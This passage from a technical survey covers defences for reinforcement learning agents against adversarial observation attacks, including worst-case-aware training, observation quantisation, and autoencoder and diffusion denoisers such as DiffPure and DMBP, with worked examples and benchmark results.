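ATLA beat the smoothness penalty in three of the four environments, most clearly on Walker2d, where the penalty had failed. PA-ATLA beat ATLA only on Ant, which has by far the largest observations and is the kind of task PA-ATLA is meant for. The ATLA agents also used the smoothness penalty everywhere except Walker2d, so these results are not pure comparisons of planning with smoothness. The scores also vary widely between episodes, and ATLA's score of 2,359 has a standard deviation of 1,721.

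Alternating training needs about twice as many environment steps as the other PPO methods, because both the agent and the attacker have to be trained. It can also be unstable, because each learns against an opponent that keeps changing. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that this instability is why their alternating version of SAC did worse than the plain smoothness penalty on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. The balance point between agent and attacker may be so sharp that training rarely settles on it.

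### Estimating the worst case without a second learner

Several later methods try to keep ATLA's long-term view without training an attacker by reinforcement learning. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, proposed WocaR, short for Worst-case-aware Robust reinforcement learning. The agent learns a second action value, $\underline{Q}$, on the assumption that an attacker will interfere at every later step:

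$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{adv}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

The set $A_{adv}(s')$ contains every action that some permitted false observation could trigger in $s'$. Convex relaxation estimates this set, so the agent needs no extra episodes. The policy then learns from a mixture of the ordinary and worst-case values, and a smoothness penalty gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters more.

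Suppose the narrow bridge is worth 10 to an undisturbed agent and −100 if an attacker pushes it off, while the wide bridge is worth 8 either way. If the worst case has weight $w$, the narrow bridge scores $10 - 110w$, and the agent prefers the wide one when $w$ exceeds 0.018. A smoothness penalty cannot change the route in a comparable way.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to a different threat, an attacker who changes the agent's actions directly. They prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the policy's true value under the best possible attack. They also found that improving the ordinary value and improving the worst-case value often require opposing changes to the policy, so they remove from each gradient the part that conflicts with the other.

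WocaR trains quickly, but its results are uneven. In the table above, it is the best PPO method on Walker2d and the worst on Ant, where it does worse than no defence. Nakanishi and colleagues tried to adapt it to SAC but could not get consistent results.

In VALT, the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. For a fixed policy, the attacker's value function is therefore the negative of the agent's value function under attack, so learning one gives the other. This lets VALT work with SAC, which reuses old experience from a replay buffer. ATLA cannot easily work with SAC because its attacker needs episodes played by the agent's current policy.

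VALT also softens the attack. Instead of always choosing the worst observation in the ε-ball, the attacker picks each one with probability

$$\nu(\hat{s}|s) \propto p(\hat{s}|s)\,\exp\big(-V(s,\hat{s})/\alpha\big)$$

Here $p$ is uniform over the ball and $V(s,\hat{s})$ is the value of being in $s$ while acting on $\hat{s}$. If two false observations would give the agent values of 10 and 8, the attacker picks the more harmful one 88% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 55% of the time at $\alpha = 10$. The VALT-SOFT variant trains a network to imitate this distribution. VALT-EPS uses a gradient search to find the worst observation, presents it with a fixed probability, and otherwise draws one at random.

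VALT clearly beat the other SAC methods on HalfCheetah and Ant, and on HalfCheetah it needed at most a tenth of ATLA's environment steps. The plain smoothness penalty did slightly better on Walker2d. On Hopper, undefended SAC had a lowest return of 2,979, above every PPO defence, so the choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the defence. The 2020 smoothness penalty with PPO had the best score on Ant, and VALT reduced SAC's clean return on HalfCheetah from 10,985 to about 6,000. VALT-SOFT also failed to train on Ant when all of its experience came from attacked episodes, another case of excessive pressure. A half-and-half mixture generally worked better.

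### Large errors in rare places

A policy may also fail because its value estimates are accurate on average but badly wrong in a few states, which an attacker will look for. Haoran Li, Zicheng Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed CAR-DQN to address this problem in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*.

The Bellman error of a state and action is the gap inside the DQN loss, $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$. Ordinary training averages its square. If the error is 0 at 999 observations and 10 at one, the average square is only 0.1, although the agent may choose a disastrous action at that one. The infinity-error is the largest absolute error anywhere, here 10. An infinity-error of at most $e$ guarantees that $Q$ is within $e/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal action value everywhere, which a small average square cannot guarantee.

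Nobody can calculate the maximum over all observations, so CAR-DQN approximates it. For each recorded step $i$, it looks for the largest error in the ε-ball, and it then gives the worst steps in the batch most of the weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s_i)} \Big|r_i + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_i,a') - Q(\hat{s},a_i)\Big|$$

The weights $w_i$ grow exponentially with the error and sum to 1.

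The CAR-DQN paper assumes that a permitted change never turns an observation into one with a different best action, and argues that exceptions are rare. Under this assumption, the best policy without an attacker is also the best policy with one, so robustness need not reduce clean return. Existing agents lose return under attack because their networks estimate $Q$ badly.

CAR-DQN assumes that a small perturbation does not change the best action, which is close to the opposite of the argument from the two bridges. On a narrow bridge, an agent slightly left of centre should step right and an agent slightly right of centre should step left, so a small false shift in the observed position changes the best action. The assumption also fails in the cart and post example and in the three-state ring, where the attacker may report any state. It is plausible for a pixel change of 1/255 in an Atari game,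 where the altered frame still shows the same scene, but much less plausible for a robot's position sensor when the attacker has a large perturbation budget. CAR-DQN therefore corrects errors in the network, while methods such as ATLA and WocaR address the choice of route.

### Training for more than one attacker

Nearly all of these methods train for one budget, and a policy can fail abruptly beyond it. The SA-DQN agent for Pong that Oikarinen and colleagues tested scored a perfect 21 at budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, but −19.75 at 5/255. Training for the ε-ball may also make a policy more fragile outside it. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that undefended agents were more robust than SA-DQN and RADIAL agents to changes in brightness, contrast and rotation.

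One response is to raise the difficulty by stages, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) builds a training curriculum on the RADIAL loss. Schott and colleagues adjust the strength of the attack at every step instead. If the narrow bridge is the only way across, an attack at full strength there makes the task impossible, while the same attack in an open field does little harm. They therefore require each attack to leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the value at stake within reach:

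$$Q_{attack}(s,a) \ge Q_{worst}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(Q_{clean}(s,a) - Q_{worst}(s,a)\big)$$

All three values assume the best policy for the given situation. If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 0 under the worst one, then at $\alpha = 0.6$ the agent must still be able to achieve at least 60 under attack. A network learns to predict the return for each attack strength, and the training procedure uses it to find the strongest permissible attack among 40 candidates. The procedure then randomly draws the strength the agent actually faces, which is about a fifth of that attack's strength on average and below it about 99% of the time.

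The value of $\alpha$ also determines which bridge the agent learns to take. Apart from a small correction, the agent prefers the safer route only if its gain in the worst case is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its loss without an attack. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the factor is 1.5. The wide bridge scores 2 lower without an attack, so it has to score more than 3 higher in the worst case, and in the example it scores 108 higher.

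Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a HalfCheetah agent for 30 million steps with this method. Agents trained at a single attack strength did well at that strength and poorly at others. Drawing the strength at random from a fixed range gave broader protection. The reward-preserving agent with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better still across the whole range and also had a higher clean return. Against some other attack types, agents trained at a single strength were still slightly better at that strength. The experiments covered one environment, with three training runs per setting and only single-step attacks, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold against SA-RL or PA-AD.

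Game theory offers a different way to prepare for several attackers. In alternating training, the agent learns to beat the latest attacker and may forget how to beat earlier ones, much as a player of rock, paper, scissors can keep switching moves without improving. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), who also developed WocaR, addressed this with GRAD in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. GRAD keeps a population of agents and a population of attackers. Each round, it computes the equilibrium between the two populations, trains a new agent against the equilibrium mixture of attackers and a new attacker against the mixture of agents, and adds both to their populations. An old attack that still works stays in the mixture, so the next agent trains against it.

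GRAD also covers attackers whose changes must be similar from one step to the next, as with a drifting sensor, so that $\|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\|$ stays below a second limit. Such an attacker has fewer options than one who can choose afresh at every step, so an agent trained against the less restricted attacker may be needlessly cautious. The gain in stability requires training two more learners in every round.

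*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents PROTECTED, a method for an agent that does not know which attacker it will face, if any. Training produces a small set of policies, each useful against some attackers. After deployment, the agent picks one policy per episode and gradually favours those that have earned the most reward. If nobody attacks, it can shift back towards a policy with a high clean return, which an agent with a single worst-case policy cannot do. But it has to observe its rewards and play enough episodes to tell the policies apart, so it has no chance to adapt if a single failure, such as falling off a bridge, ends its deployment.

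## The case for coarsening observations

An attack with a small budget depends on the policy reacting to small differences in its input. Quantisation removes many of these differences by replacing each observation with the nearest of a limited set of values, so a true reading and a slightly altered one often reach the policy as the same input. The designer does not have to train an attacker or predict the attack, and the learning algorithm barely changes.

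### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi proposed the idea for image classifiers in *Feature Squeezing* (2018). One of their two methods reduces an image's colour depth, the number of brightness levels a pixel can take. Many slightly different images then become identical, which leaves the attacker fewer distinct images to search. They used squeezing to detect attacks. If squeezing an image changes the classifier's prediction a lot, someone has probably tampered with it.

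In *Latent Representation of Input*, a class project, Poudel (2021) applied the squeezing step to the input of a trained Pong agent without retraining it. The step reduced each pixel from 256 levels to 16. A fast gradient sign attack with a budget of 0.003 made the agent lose every episode 0–21 when its input was not squeezed. With squeezing, the agent won every point under the same attack, slightly better than its average of 19.75 with no attack and no squeezing.

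However, Pong is close to the ideal case. Sixteen levels between 0 and 1 are about 0.067 apart, which is 22 times the budget, and a Pong frame is mostly a few flat shades. If none of those shades lies near a rounding boundary, the attack changes almost nothing. The attacker also did not know about the squeezing, and *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already shown that attackers who do know can defeat colour-depth reduction in image classifiers.

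### What happens at the edge of a bin

A robot's joint angles and velocities have no common scale like pixel brightness. Luu, Kang and colleagues therefore adapted bit-depth reduction by dividing each dimension into bins of equal width $w$ and rounding every reading to the nearest bin value:

$$T(x) = w \cdot \mathrm{round}(x/w)$$

Suppose the bins are 0.2 wide, so that readings are rounded to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and an attacker has a budget of 0.05. A true reading of 0.42 can become anything from 0.37 to 0.47, all of which rounds to 0.4, so the attack has no effect. A true reading of 0.48 also rounds to 0.4, but the attacker can raise it to 0.53, which rounds to 0.6. In this case, rounding turns a change of 0.05 into one of 0.2, four times as large.

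A reading is at risk if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary. Each bin has a strip of width $\varepsilon$ at either end, so if readings are spread evenly, the share at risk is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{w}$$

up to a maximum of 1. In the example this is half of all readings. An observation with $d$ independent readings is completely safe only if every one of them is, which has probability $(1 - 2\varepsilon/w)^d$. With half the readings at risk, that is 6% for four readings and about 1 in 2,000 for eleven, the number in a Hopper observation. A single jump need not ruin an episode, but the attacker can choose among all the available jumps at every step.

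Wider bins help less than one might hope. For an even chance that all eleven Hopper readings are safe at the usual budget of 0.075, the bins would have to be about 2.5 wide. For Ant, with 111 readings and a budget of 0.15, they would have to be about 48 wide. The widths that Luu, Kang and colleagues actually chose were far smaller:

| Environment | ε | Bin width | 2ε / width | PA-AD return, no defence | PA-AD return, rounding |
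|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 0.05 | 6 | −962 | 899 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 0.15 | 1 | 1,028 | 1,774 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,782 | 5,968 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 | 0.05 | 12 | 188 | 789 |
| Reacher | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5 | −21.4 | −17.3 |

The ratio is meaningful only if the budget and the bin width are in the same units. They are, because the attacker in the paper's algorithm alters the environment's state vector before it is rounded. It is less clear whether the budgets are as severe as in other work, because the rounding algorithm has no normalisation step, whereas Zhang and colleagues applied the same Hopper and Walker2d budgets to normalised states.

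In all five environments the ratio is at least 1, so the attacker can push every reading across a boundary. Rounding also does not reduce the average push. On Hopper, a push of 0.075 in a fixed direction has a 50% chance of moving the rounded value by 0.15 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average shift is still 0.075. On Ant, a push of 0.15 is exactly three bins, so rounding leaves a full-strength attack unchanged.

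The returns still improved, and on Walker2d they more than tripled. Rounding alone cannot have removed these perturbations, so something else must explain much of the gain.

One possible explanation for the gain is a weakness in the attack. The grey-box attackers in the table knew the policy but not the rounding, and they calculated their perturbations by feeding the policy unrounded observations. A policy trained on rounded inputs has only seen values such as 0.4 and 0.6. Its response to 0.47 depends on how the network happens to interpolate between such values, so the gradient there may point the attacker in a poor direction. Part of the gain does disappear when the attacker accounts for the rounding. The other possible explanation is that training on coarse inputs changes the policy.

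### Learning from coarse inputs

Poudel did not need to retrain the Pong agent because squeezing hardly altered the frames. With wide bins, a policy trained on exact readings would receive inputs that differ noticeably from the ones it learned on, and its action for the binned value 0.4 might suit an exact reading of 0.40 but not 0.48. Luu, Kang and colleagues therefore apply the same transformation in training and in use, so the policy learns one action for each bin that works acceptably for all the states inside it. The critics, the networks that estimate $Q$ during training, still receive the exact state, so coarsening does not make the estimates from which the policy learns less precise.

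The best evidence that such training steadies a policy comes from work with a different purpose. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, wanted policies small enough for cheap, low-power chips. They trained Soft Actor-Critic agents whose inputs, weights and internal values all had only a few bits. With $b$ bits, a reading $x$ becomes the integer

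$$\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(2^{b-1}x/s),\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1\big)$$

where $s$ is a learned scale and clipping moves anything outside the range to its nearest end. Three bits give eight possible values.

Kresse and Lampert then added Gaussian noise to the normalised observations, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. At the higher noise levels, the quantised policies matched or beat full-precision ones on all five robots they tested. They suggest that this is because two nearly identical states can fall into different bins, so during training the policy keeps encountering sudden jumps in its input when the state has barely changed. To earn a high return despite these jumps, it has to act similarly in neighbouring bins. Coarsening would then work partly as implicit smoothness regularisation, with the jumps serving as the perturbations.

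This would explain how rounding can help even when the attacker can push every reading across a bin boundary. The attacker can still cause a jump, but the policy has already encountered such jumps. It also fits a Hopper experiment in which Luu, Kang and colleagues varied the bin width. With bins of 0.05, the agent was about as fragile as one with no defence, which makes sense because a policy would need little steadiness to handle such small jumps. Wider bins gave more protection until they became so wide that the clean return collapsed.

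The explanation is still a hypothesis. The noise test used the final chip-ready policies, which also had weights of two or three bits and, on four of the five robots, fewer hidden neurons than the full-precision policy. On Hopper and Humanoid, the hidden layers had 16 neurons instead of 256. Either difference could make a policy less sensitive, and Kresse and Lampert also mention noisier gradient updates as a possible cause. Random noise is also a weak test. A cleaner experiment would quantise only the inputs, then measure how much the policy's action changes between neighbouring bins.

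Training on coarse inputs might even change the agent's route. The agent can never locate itself more precisely than the width of a bin. If that makes the narrow bridge dangerous, the agent will fall off it in ordinary training, with no attacker present, and may learn to take the wide one. Luu, Kang and colleagues did not examine whether their agents chose different routes, so this argument for the method is still untested.

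Coarsening removes information the agent needs when the best action changes within a bin. In the example of the cart rolling towards a post, bins 0.2 wide round both the true offset of 0.03 and the false report of −0.02 to 0, so the attack fails. But the reading no longer shows which side of the post the cart is on. If the cart always swerves right at a reading of 0, it will hit the post whenever it is slightly to the left, even without an attacker. Training can help only by teaching the cart to steer away earlier.

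### The straight-through gradient

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which passes slopes backwards from the output to each weight. Rounding blocks this because its slope is zero everywhere except at the boundaries, where it does not exist. For example, raising a reading from 0.42 to 0.43 leaves the rounded value at 0.4. The usual workaround is the straight-through gradient, which uses the rounded value in the forward calculation but treats the quantiser's output as equal to its input in the backward calculation, giving a slope of 1. For the corridor cart with a gain of 4, the true slope of the action with respect to the reading is 0 and the straight-through slope is 4.

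The policy's weights come after the input quantiser, so their gradients are computed in the normal way. The gradient approximation matters for whatever lies inside or before the quantiser. Kresse and Lampert need it to learn the scale $s$ and to train through the rounding between layers. An attacker who knows about the quantiser can also use the approximation to get a gradient for the observation, which lies before the quantiser.

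### Learned codebooks

Equal-width bins assign as many values to rare readings as to common ones. Vector quantisation instead learns its list of permitted values, called a codebook, from the states the agent visits.

Luu, Nguyen and colleagues give every observation dimension its own codebook of only 4 to 16 values. Separate codebooks make sense because a shared one would have to represent both joint angles and fast-changing velocities. The codebooks also have to change as the agent learns, since a robot that has learned to run visits different states from one that keeps falling over. The method updates them faster as the agent improves.

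A rough calculation shows why using so few values is attractive. Suppose each of Hopper's eleven readings is spread evenly between −2 and 2 and the attacker's budget is 0.075. With 16 evenly spaced values, the attacker can move 60% of readings to a different value, and the chance that all eleven are safe is about 1 in 24,000. With 4 values, the attacker can move only 15% of readings and the chance rises to 17%, although most observations still contain at least one reading that the attacker can move.

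Kresse and Lampert matched full-precision returns with only 8 values per sensor reading on Ant and Walker2d and 16 on Humanoid. Hopper needed 64 and HalfCheetah 256, so the right number depends heavily on the task. They attribute the lower returns at low precision to the network's first layer, where similar readings become indistinguishable.

Luu, Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation between input distance and lost return. This correlation does not show how much of the protection comes from absorbing attacks and how much from a steadier policy, because a large change in the input would hurt even a steady policy, though less.

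Researchers still study learned codebooks outside reinforcement learning. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) uses one to protect networks that classify radio signals. An encoder first compresses the waveform, and training is meant to make the codebook keep only the waveform's important features and discard the perturbation.

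### Quantising the whole state

Luu, Kang and colleagues also tried a codebook of complete state vectors. They fit it with K-means, a clustering method that places $K$ points, called centroids, to minimise the total squared distance from each recorded state to its nearest centroid. The policy then receives the nearest centroid in place of the observation. They update the codebook while the agent trains and keep it fixed afterwards. $K$ was 100,000 for Walker2d and 500,000 for Ant and Hopper.

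These numbers are small for the spaces involved. A grid with just 4 values in each of Hopper's eleven dimensions has 4.2 million points. A grid of 500,000 centroids would have about 3.3 values per dimension on Hopper and 1.1 on Ant.

Whole-state quantisation also accounts for which readings occur together. Suppose a robot has two readings that always rise and fall together, and the codebook has two centroids, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The true state is (0.4, 0.2) and the attacker's budget is 0.15 per reading. If each reading were rounded separately to 0 or 1, the attacker could raise the first to 0.55 and change the policy's input to (1, 0), a combination it has never received. With K-means, the attacker's best attempt, (0.55, 0.35), is still closer to (0, 0), so the policy's input does not change.

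More generally, a state lying exactly on a centroid $c$ stays there under every permitted attack if each other centroid $c'$ satisfies

$$\|c' - c\|_2^2 > 2\varepsilon\,\|c' - c\|_1$$

The left side is the sum of the squared differences between the two centroids, and the right side is $2\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences. In one dimension, the condition requires the centroids to be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Bins 0.05 wide can never meet it at a budget of 0.15, because the centres of neighbouring bins are only 0.05 apart. Centroids can meet it if the agent's states are sparse enough, but most real states lie between centroids and tolerate only smaller perturbations.

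On Ant, K-means does appear to absorb the perturbations. Across five grey-box attacks, the K-means agent's mean return stayed between 4,485 and 4,737, close to its clean return of 4,785. Under PA-AD, it scored 4,569, compared with 899 for plain rounding. However, the defence lowered the clean return well below the undefended agent's 6,859. On Walker2d, where plain rounding already worked well, K-means did slightly worse than rounding under every attack.

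If coarseness is what protects the agent, a larger codebook should protect it less. Luu, Kang and colleagues found strong robustness on Reacher at every size they tested, so they recommend starting small to save computation. But this is a weak test of coarseness, because the sizes ranged from 50,000 to 500,000, and in eleven dimensions a codebook ten times as large brings the centroids only about 19% closer together.

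The size of the codebooks also raises doubts about whether coarseness explains the protection. The Hopper agent trained for a million steps and had 500,000 centroids. The Inverted Pendulum agent trained for 200,000 steps and had 300,000 centroids, more than the number of states it could have visited. A codebook this large works more like a memory of past states, in which the agent looks up the one closest to its current observation. Much of the protection may come from keeping implausible observations away from the policy, which does not require throwing away much detail.

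## The case for reconstructing the true observation

A separate model can keep implausible observations from reaching a policy without coarsening the input. The model receives the altered observation, estimates what the agent should have seen, and passes that estimate to the unchanged policy. Researchers call this denoising, or purification if the model is generative.

The policy trains on clean observations, so $T$ in the transformation bound is the identity, and $T'$ is the denoiser. The distance to reduce is the reconstruction error, $\|s - T'(\hat{s})\|_2$. The left side of the bound now starts from the original agent's value, so the bound covers the whole loss in value, not just the part caused by the attack. Unlike a quantiser, which always discards information, a perfect denoiser would restore the full clean return.

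The approach also works for policies that can't be retrained against an attacker, such as those learned from a fixed dataset, and it doesn't make the policy cautious. If the denoiser recovers the true observation, the agent can still cross a narrow bridge, although a bad reconstruction there is as dangerous as a successful attack.

### Autoencoders that learn to undo an attack

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network that compresses an input into a short code and a decoder network that expands the code again. When trained on altered inputs with the clean originals as targets, it learns to remove the alterations. *Ignore the noise* (2018), a conference talk, proposed cleaning an agent's images in this way before they reach the policy.

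Luu, Kang and colleagues built such denoisers for simulated robots in four steps:

1. Train a Soft Actor-Critic agent as usual and keep its replay buffer.
2. For each stored state $s$, use the Min Q attack to find an altered version $\hat{s}$ within the budget.
3. Train an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$ to minimise $\|s - D(E(\hat{s}))\|_2^2$.
4. After deployment, pass every observation through both networks before it reaches the policy.

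Min Q works on the stored states, so no robot has to move under attack to produce the training data. They also tried a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, with a penalty that pulls the distribution towards a standard normal one. They gave this penalty a weight of only 0.0001, which may be why the two versions performed so similarly. The attacker in the table knew the policy but not the denoiser:

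| Mean return | Clean, no defence | Clean, autoencoder | Clean, variational | PA-AD, no defence | PA-AD, autoencoder | PA-AD, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,859 | 6,002 | 5,957 | −962 | 1,384 | 1,646 |
| Hopper | 3,476 | 3,195 | 3,189 | 1,028 | 1,499 | 1,704 |
| Walker2d | 6,242 | 6,211 | 6,184 | 1,782 | 3,280 | 3,240 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 188 | 489 | 534 |
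| Reacher | −3.7 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −21.4 | −14.9 | −14.7 |

The denoisers helped in every environment, although they had been trained on Min Q and not on PA-AD. But they recovered only a modest part of the lost return on Ant and Hopper, and they reduced the clean return on Ant by about 13%. A denoiser trained only on altered inputs will also change clean ones. Training on one attack can even make a denoiser harmful under other perturbations. Under random noise, the Hopper agent scored 2,967 without a defence and 2,303 with the autoencoder.

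The bound depends on the largest reconstruction error anywhere, but the autoencoder minimises the average squared error over stored states. As with the Bellman error, this average can be small even when a few errors are large.

RL-VAEGAN, which Hu and Sun proposed in 2021, treats clean and attacked frames as two visual styles of the same content and translates each incoming frame into the clean style. It combines variational autoencoders with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to generate realistic images by training against another that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The method depends on the attack leaving the frame's content intact.

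### Detecting an attack before denoising

A defence can avoid damaging clean observations by denoising only when something looks wrong. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) puts a detector in front of the denoiser. Both are variational autoencoders built from gated recurrent units, which carry memory from one time step to the next, so they process sequences of observations rather than single ones.

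The detector learns from clean sequences to reproduce them, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. If the error is below a threshold, the policy receives the observation unchanged. Otherwise, it receives a replacement from the denoiser, which has learned to turn altered sequences back into clean ones.

Xiong and colleagues tested the scheme on continuous control tasks against four kinds of attack, with both deterministic and stochastic policies. They found that it performed about as well as the best adversarial training methods of the time, even though it doesn't change the policy or require collecting data from an environment under attack.

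However, the threshold introduces a trade-off. A false alarm only adds the denoiser's error to a clean observation, but a missed attack reaches an unprotected policy. With a low threshold, the scheme behaves like a denoiser that is always on, while a high threshold can miss small perturbations that may still be enough to change the action.

### Adding noise to remove a perturbation

Luu, Kang and colleagues had to choose an attack to train their denoisers on, but diffusion purification uses a model trained only on clean examples. The model learns to generate data by reversing the gradual addition of random noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to protect image classifiers. Their method, DiffPure, adds some noise to the attacked image and then removes it.

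The forward process shrinks the image slightly and adds noise at a rate $\beta(t)$. There is no need to simulate it step by step, because the result at a chosen time $t^*$ has a simple form:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha = e^{-\int_0^{t^*}\beta(t)\,dt}$$

Here $x_a$ is the attacked image and $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The reverse process then runs from $t^*$ back to 0:

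$$d\hat{x} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[\hat{x} + 2\,s_\theta(\hat{x},t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

The time step $dt$ is negative, and $\bar{w}$ is a source of fresh random noise. The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable.

The diffusion model has learned to remove random noise, not the precise pattern of an adversarial perturbation. Adding enough noise to the attacked image hides that pattern and produces the kind of input that the model can handle. Suppose a true reading and a false one are 0.05 apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their noisy versions is about 0.12 with $\alpha = 0.99$, but only about 0.011 with $\alpha = 0.9$, which makes the two almost impossible to tell apart. Nie, Guo and colleagues prove more generally that the divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images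 always shrinks as the forward process continues.

Noise that hides a perturbation also hides real differences of the same size. For the cart rolling towards a post, offsets of 0.03 and −0.02 are also 0.05 apart, and they require opposite actions. The noise therefore has to be strong enough to hide the perturbation but weak enough to preserve what matters for the task. This is fairly easy for a picture of a cat, because the features that identify the cat are much larger than the perturbation. With a position sensor, the differences that matter may be no larger than the perturbation.

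The DiffPure paper also gives a bound on the reconstruction error, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma\,C_s, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(t)\,dt$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's perturbation, $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants, and $\gamma$ is not the discount factor. Both later terms in the bound grow with $t^*$, which explains why too much noise is harmful. The right-hand side is never smaller than the original perturbation, so the bound can't show that purification helps. The evidence for that is experimental. Against a strong standard set of attacks, DiffPure classified up to 5.44 percentage points more images correctly than the best adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.68 points more on ImageNet.

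*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) combines purification with worst-case reasoning. It reports that purification also brings altered game frames closer to the originals, but each additional diffusion step slows the agent down.

### What an agent can learn from its last few steps

A classifier receives a single picture with no history, so a denoiser has to rely on what pictures usually look like. In reinforcement learning, a denoiser can also use the agent's previous observations and, more importantly, its past actions, which together with physics limit where the agent can be now.

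Suppose the corridor cart was 0.10 to the right of the centre line one step ago, give or take 0.02. Its last action moved it left by between 0.02 and 0.04, so it must now be between 0.04 and 0.10. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 reports 0.14, which alone would put the cart between 0.09 and 0.19. The two ranges overlap only between 0.09 and 0.10, so the cart must be there. The attack has backfired, because a smaller perturbation would have left a wider range of possible positions.

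The best argument for bringing purification into reinforcement learning is that the attacker has to produce observations that are individually plausible and also fit the agent's own movements. This restricts the attacker much more tightly than the ε-ball does.

### DMBP

The Diffusion Model-Based Predictor (*DMBP*; Yang and Xu, 2024) is a diffusion denoiser built around this idea. It is designed for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. Such an agent cannot practise against an attacker, so a denoiser that trains on the same dataset is particularly useful.

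At each time step $t$, the method works as follows:

1. It takes the altered observation $\tilde{s}_t$, the agent's last action $a_{t-1}$ and a short history $\tau_{t-1}$ of earlier reconstructions. For the robots described here, the history is four states long.
2. It treats $\tilde{s}_t$ as a state that has already gone through part of the forward process. DiffPure adds noise at this point, but DMBP only rescales the observation.
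3. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise in the observation from all these inputs, and the method removes some of it. It repeats this for up to 10 diffusion steps.
4. It runs the whole procedure 50 times in parallel and averages the results. The average goes to the policy and into the history for the next step.

One diffusion step, from $i$ to $i-1$, is

$$\tilde{s}_t^{\,i-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\left(\tilde{s}_t^{\,i} - \frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_i}}\,\epsilon_\theta(\tilde{s}_t^{\,i}, a_{t-1}, \tau_{t-1}, i)\right) + \sqrt{\tilde{\beta}_i}\,\epsilon$$

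where $\beta_i$ is the amount of noise at step $i$, $\alpha_i = 1-\beta_i$, and $\bar{\alpha}_i$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to $i$. The last term adds a little fresh noise of variance $\tilde{\beta}_i$, except at the final step.

Yang and Xu found that feeding the network all the past states and the action directly gave poor estimates, partly because the most recent state matters far more than older ones. They therefore pass the history through a U-Net, a network that combines fine and coarse features, and give the latest reconstruction to the noise predictor separately.

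### Training on its own mistakes

A denoiser that uses its earlier outputs can compound its own errors. If it places the cart 0.03 too far left, its next prediction starts from the wrong position, and the error may grow. Ordinary training makes this worse because it supplies the true past states as history, so the network never learns to handle the imperfect history it will receive when deployed.

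Yang and Xu address this by training on stretches of $M$ consecutive steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde{s}_t^{\,i}, a_{t-1}, \tau_{t-1}, i) - \epsilon_t\big\|^2 + \sum_{m=t+1}^{t+M-1} \big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde{s}_m^{\,i}, a_{m-1}, \bar{\tau}_{m-1}, i) - \epsilon_m\big\|^2\right]$$

The first term uses the true history $\tau$. In the sum, the history $\bar{\tau}$ gradually fills up with the network's own reconstructions, which it computes in one go as

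$$\bar{s}_m = \frac{\tilde{s}_m^{\,i} - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_i}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_i}}$$

For example, if the true reading is 0.40, $\bar{\alpha}_i = 0.99$ and the noise value is 0.5, the noisy reading is 0.448. If the network predicts a noise value of 0.45 instead of 0.5, the reconstruction is 0.405, and the network then denoises the next state with that slightly wrong value in its history.

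With $M = 1$ the sum disappears and this becomes ordinary diffusion training. On Hopper with expert data, the $M = 1$ version accumulated severe errors and got worse as training continued. Performance levelled off at $M = 6$. This is convincing evidence that errors accumulate and that the longer training window reduces them, at least under the random noise used in that experiment.

### How well DMBP restores performance

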